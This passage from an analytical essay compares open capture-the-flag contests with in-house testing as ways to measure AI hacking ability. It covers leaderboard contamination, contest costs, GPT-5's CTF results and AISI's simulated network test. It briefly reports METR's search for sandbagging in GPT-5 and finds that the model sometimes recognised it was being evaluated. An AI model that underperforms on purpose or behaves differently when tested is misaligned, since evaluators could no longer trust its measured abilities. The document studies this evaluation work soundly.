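Both the rankings and the time horizon depend on human competitors working without AI, which open contests can no longer guarantee. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 had an AI agent at Hack The Box's 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark. In all, 54 teams had registered 93 accounts for agents.

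These agents held 2.7% of the accounts and submitted only 4.2% of the flags. The count includes only accounts that teams had designated for agents, so it would miss a player who asked a chatbot for the answer and submitted the flag personally. It also doesn't show that agents caused those teams' high rankings, since strong teams may have adopted agents sooner. The median solve came 26 hours into the event in 2024 and 13.8 hours in 2026, but the challenges and entrants also changed, and Pogorelec notes that the data cannot separate the causes.

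AI help now makes a large difference to weaker players too. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes experiments in which people with eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025 still found the harder CTF challenges very difficult. People with no security expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents. A beginner's place on an open leaderboard may therefore reflect the agent's skill more than the beginner's.

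If Palisade repeated its contests today under the same rules, a top-5% finish could mean that an AI had beaten human teams that were also using AI. Solving times would also be a poor measure of human ability, because a challenge that takes an AI-assisted team ten minutes might take an unaided one an hour. To recover a human baseline, organisers would have to rank unaided teams separately and ensure that they didn't use AI, which is difficult when everyone plays remotely on their own computer.

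## Whether open competition beats in-house evaluation on cost and accuracy

Palisade entered its own agents in both contests, so the results show what the outside teams added. At AI vs. Humans, the outside teams solved no challenge that Palisade's own agents missed. CAI, the best outside agent, and Palisade's Claude Code agent solved the same 19 of the 20 challenges, and no AI team solved the other one.

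Petrov and Volkov write that the four agents that solved 19 of the 20 challenges show "the power of crowdsourcing". They had based their expectations on React&Plan, which solved 14, but Palisade closed that gap itself by running a second agent built on a commercial product. The contest may have given the team a reason to try that agent, but a rule that in-house testers always try a second harness would have done the same. The contest is also weak evidence against crowdsourcing, because an outside team with a far better method could have beaten Palisade by only one challenge.

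At Cyber Apocalypse, CAI solved 20 challenges, while Palisade's best agent, held back by an unsuitable harness, solved five. Having a second team enter protects against this kind of mistake, so the result counts in favour of outside entrants. But CAI was the only outside agent, and an in-house team that had prepared for the event would have been a much stronger rival.

Neither contest included a matched in-house evaluation, in which staff work on the same challenges with the same model, budget and deadline. The comparison would also have to account for luck. Suppose ten agents each have an independent 50% chance of solving each of 20 challenges. Each solves ten on average, but the best will typically solve 13 or 14. In-house staff could get the same benefit by running one agent ten times and keeping the best score, so a crowd would have to beat that score to show that its variety of methods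 helped.

### A larger field at NeuroGrid

Hack The Box's NeuroGrid competition in November 2025 came closer to drawing a real crowd. The company's March 2026 report, *Stop Hiring Like It's 2025*, compares 120 AI-agent teams with 958 human teams, counting only teams that attempted at least one challenge. Teams had 72 hours for 36 challenges in nine subject areas. The best human team solved all 36, and the best AI team solved 32.

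The spread in the AI teams' scores is good evidence for inviting many entrants. Teams that solved at least one challenge solved 27% of the challenges on average, and the best team solved 89%. A sponsor who had hired one typical entrant would have badly underestimated what AI could do. But an AI company's specialists are not typical entrants, and the figures don't show where such a team would have placed.

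Pooling the AI teams' results added very little. Together, the 120 teams solved 33 challenges, one more than the best team alone, and left three unsolved. Having many teams was therefore useful mainly for finding the best one.

One entrant's record shows how much the choice of model and harness mattered. In *Neurogrid CTF*, 0ca describes coming fifth with an agent called BoxPwnr. A free model solved eight challenges, and stronger models in the same harness solved ten more. 0ca then solved five by using a coding assistant more interactively, another three with Claude Code, and another four with OpenAI's Codex. This supports the idea that different methods solve different challenges, although the later methods also benefited from extra time. It also shows that one person can supply much of that variety. 0ca tried Codex only on the last day and regretted not running all the tools in parallel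 from the start.

The comparison with humans is less reliable. Hack The Box did not randomly assign teams to work with or without AI, although it calls NeuroGrid the "largest controlled comparison" of its kind. People who can build a hacking agent may also be better hackers than the average entrant in the human contest. The AI teams also had human overseers, whose involvement varied. 0ca describes a purely supervisory role but also reports that five challenges were solved interactively.

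Hack The Box's figure of a 3.2 times higher solve rate for AI teams depends heavily on how it was calculated. The company divided the AI solve rate by the human one for each challenge, then averaged the ratios, which gives great weight to challenges that few humans solved. If AI teams solve one challenge 60% of the time and another 5% of the time, against 50% and 1% for humans, the ratios are 1.2 and 5. These average 3.1, although the AI teams' average solve rate is only 1.27 times the humans'. Among teams with at least one solve, Hack The Box reports solve rates of 27% for AI and 16% for humans, a ratio of about 1.7.

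Hack The Box also has a commercial interest in the subject. In its report, it urges security chiefs to spend more on training, which it sells. Less than two weeks after NeuroGrid, it launched a product for benchmarking AI security agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025). The basic solve counts are still useful, but the multipliers and the advice to employers deserve more caution.

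### Who paid for the $7,500 result

Petrov and Volkov stress that AI teams saturated the AI vs. Humans competition "for a prize pool of only $7500". That sum excludes the organisers' costs and the entrants' work.

CAI took about 500 hours to develop and won $750, or about $1.50 an hour. At the $48.54 an hour that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues use to value human security work in their benchmarks, that development would have cost about $24,000, more than three times the entire prize pool.

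| Cost | Who bore it | Known amount |
|---|---|---|
| Prize pool | Palisade | $7,500 |
| CAI's development | Alias Robotics | About 500 hours, or $24,000 |
| Imperturbable's development | James Lucassen | 17 hours, or $825 |
| Other entrants' labour | Entrants | Not reported |
| Model fees | Entrants | Not reported |
| Organisation | Palisade and Hack The Box | Not reported |
| Challenges and platform | Hack The Box | Not reported |

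Only part of the $24,000 should count as a cost of the contest, because Alias Robotics built CAI as a general product and used it in other contests and in bug bounty programmes. Lucassen's agent also solved 19 challenges after only 17 hours of work, so 500 hours was far more than this contest required. Model fees were probably small by comparison, since CAI's makers report spending $109 on them across a separate set of 54 exercises.

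The entrants' unpaid work saves the sponsor money but may raise the total cost, since many teams may build similar agents. A sponsor also can't count on people working for free. None of the start-ups that Palisade invited took part, and later contests offered larger prizes. NeuroGrid offered $50,000, but sources differ on what that covered. 0ca describes it as AI credits for the top three teams, while CAI's makers describe it as the top prize. Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge*, in which people tried to break into networks by working through coding agents, offered $100,000.

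Petrov and Volkov give no cost for equivalent in-house work, but the five weeks Palisade spent on InterCode-CTF allow a rough estimate. One person working full time would have spent 200 hours, costing about $9,700 at the same hourly rate. Two people would have cost about $19,000. The prize pool was smaller than either estimate, but the cost of the organisers' time could easily make up the difference.

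The paper also suggests that AI tracks may need "little or no ongoing funding" once they are popular, because people already hold hundreds of CTFs each year. That depends on volunteers still writing challenges, and *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* warns that AI is weakening their motivation. Volunteers often write challenges to teach something, and they get no useful feedback when contestants give the problem to a language model. If fewer people write good challenges for free, sponsors will have to pay for them, and open competition will lose one of its main savings over in-house testing.

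### What a contest measures well

Anthropic gives five reasons for entering Claude in competitions: they provide human baselines, last several days, impose a deadline, sometimes include live opponents, and use challenges the model cannot have seen in training. Human baselines and new challenges are the clearest advantages over a fixed in-house test, and AI vs. Humans had both. It did not have live opponents, which Claude faced only in the collegiate defence contests.

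Open competitions can also expose weaknesses a test designer would not think to look for. In one defence contest, a server displayed an animated aquarium whenever anyone logged on. The text characters that made up the fish filled Claude's context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. The harness then summarised the session for a fresh copy of Claude, which lost track of the attempt to log on, and Claude never got into the server.

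Anthropic likes the deadline because several days is too short to improve the model itself, which forces "an honest snapshot" of its abilities. But an elicitation bounty is meant to find the most a model can do, and a team that runs out of time may stop well short of that. 0ca, for instance, found a better tool only on the last day. An in-house team can keep working until its improvements stop helping.

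Contests also usually give one result per entrant, so it is hard to tell a reliable skill from a lucky run. Entrants choose their own models and budgets, so a better result could come from the model, the harness or the money spent. Outside evaluators can avoid this second problem without a contest by running different models on the same tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models this way on hacking tests. On one test, which used real software and hardware, the success rate on the hard challenges was 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 39% for GPT-6 Astra.

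The most serious limitation is that solving puzzles differs from carrying out full attacks. On Hack The Box's platform, CAI was faster than the first human solver on 15 of 18 self-contained challenges, but on only one of 11 full machines, where an attacker has to find a way in and then gain complete control. CAI's makers attribute this to its trouble with long chains of steps, though they add that people compete much harder on the machines. AI vs. Humans consisted entirely of self-contained puzzles, so even a perfect score would have shown little about an AI's ability to carry out a full attack.

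In their later paper, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that contests made up of separate puzzles are now "a solved game" for well-built agents, and they want contests in which teams attack and defend systems. The phrase overstates their evidence, since CAI solved fewer than a third of the challenges at Cyber Apocalypse and missed four of 45 flags at NeuroGrid. They also accuse AI developers of publishing in-house results without costs or agent designs. According to their paper, Anthropic allowed up to 30 attempts on some challenges in its tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues sell a competing product, but undisclosed budgets still make in-house scores hard to interpret.

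### GPT-5 in contests and in OpenAI's tests

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, offers the nearest thing to a comparison of the two methods on one model. In its system card, the safety report published with the model, OpenAI rated GPT-5's hacking ability as unremarkable. According to the card, as quoted in *XBOW Unleashes GPT-5's Hidden Hacking Power, Doubling Performance* (de Moor and Ziegler, 2025), GPT-5 performed "comparably to OpenAI o3" on CTF challenges and could not complete any simulated network attack unaided. OpenAI added that its results were probably lower bounds, since better elicitation could raise them.

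Palisade then entered GPT-5 in three demanding CTFs. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reports that the model came 25th of 368 active teams in the ASIS qualifying round, 49th of 474 at CorCTF and 43rd of 518 at snakeCTF. Palisade used a minimal harness. Its researchers pasted each challenge into ChatGPT with a short request to solve it, or used Codex. When an answer failed, they showed ChatGPT the error message, and it corrected its work.

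These results are consistent with OpenAI's, though they sound much more impressive. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3, while Palisade compared it with other contestants, and GPT-5 could match o3 and still beat most of them. GPT-5 solved only ten challenges across the three contests. The versions also differed, as the system card's result is for gpt-5-thinking and Palisade's solving times for its three featured challenges are for GPT-5 Pro.

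The abstract's comparison with famous teams may also overstate GPT-5's skill. GPT-5 finished one place behind the world's third-ranked team and one ahead of the seventh, but the third-ranked team finished 24th, so it probably did not compete at full strength. Better evidence of skill is that GPT-5 solved two challenges that fewer than 10% of teams solved.

The two assessments agree about complete attacks. Reworr and colleagues write that AI still needed human guidance to combine separate exploits into a full campaign, which is consistent with GPT-5's failure in OpenAI's simulated networks. The contests also compared AI with humans, while the in-house tests provided evidence about longer attacks. The contest evidence came from one organisation testing AI in somebody else's competition, so it supports using live CTFs to measure AI capability but not the claim that a crowd elicits more capability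 than a single team.

De Moor and Ziegler, of the security start-up Xbow, offer a stronger challenge to OpenAI's assessment. Xbow's agent passed 79% of an internal benchmark with GPT-5, up from 55% with a mix of Claude Sonnet and Gemini models. They also got little benefit from o3, which OpenAI had found comparable to GPT-5. Xbow therefore seems to have found an improvement that OpenAI's CTF tests missed, without offering a prize. But the company was promoting its own product. It also did not test GPT-5 outside its platform, so the doubling in the article's title reflects a change of model, not the effect of a better harness.

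OpenAI's own tests did show later progress. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats* reports that scores on its CTF tests rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

### Access, repetition and realistic networks

In-house evaluators and their chosen partners can get information about a model that contestants cannot. OpenAI gave METR background information about GPT-5 and, in some tests, access to its written reasoning. METR used this to look for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance in an evaluation. It examined 789 runs with an automated monitor and found no clear evidence of sandbagging, but when it read transcripts by hand, it found that the model sometimes recognised that it was being tested. Reworr and colleagues published their conversations with GPT-5 but could not see its internal reasoning,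 so they had to reconstruct why its solutions worked.

Evaluators with special access can also test models before release and without safeguards. AISI did both with GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI later released the model with tighter protections and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. Entrants in an open contest would normally have only the public version. If it refused to help, the result would show how well the safeguards worked but little about what the model could do without them.

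AISI could also repeat the test. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. If the runs are independent, 12 successes out of 12 rule out a true success rate below about 78% with 95% confidence, while a single success would rule out only rates below 5%. Most contest results provide no such measure of reliability.

The runs were cheap, with a median cost of about $168 per success for GPT-6.2 Astra. The larger expense was the network, which took five months to design, build and secure. A contest organiser who wanted equally realistic tasks would have to do much the same work and fund it separately from the prizes.

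Zero Energy also had weaknesses. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. No security team was watching for intruders, and the network had no cloud systems or real users. AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", so even this in-house test does not show the most the models could do.

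The March contests provided plenty of comparisons between AI and people, but AISI's test on the Zero Energy network provided none. Some coverage contrasted the fastest AI run, at just over five hours, with the five months spent building the network, but Thesis9 points out that this compares passing a test with making one. Having skilled human teams attack a copy of the network would provide a human comparison, but it would risk making the solution public. AISI could then no longer assume that a new model was seeing the network for the first time.
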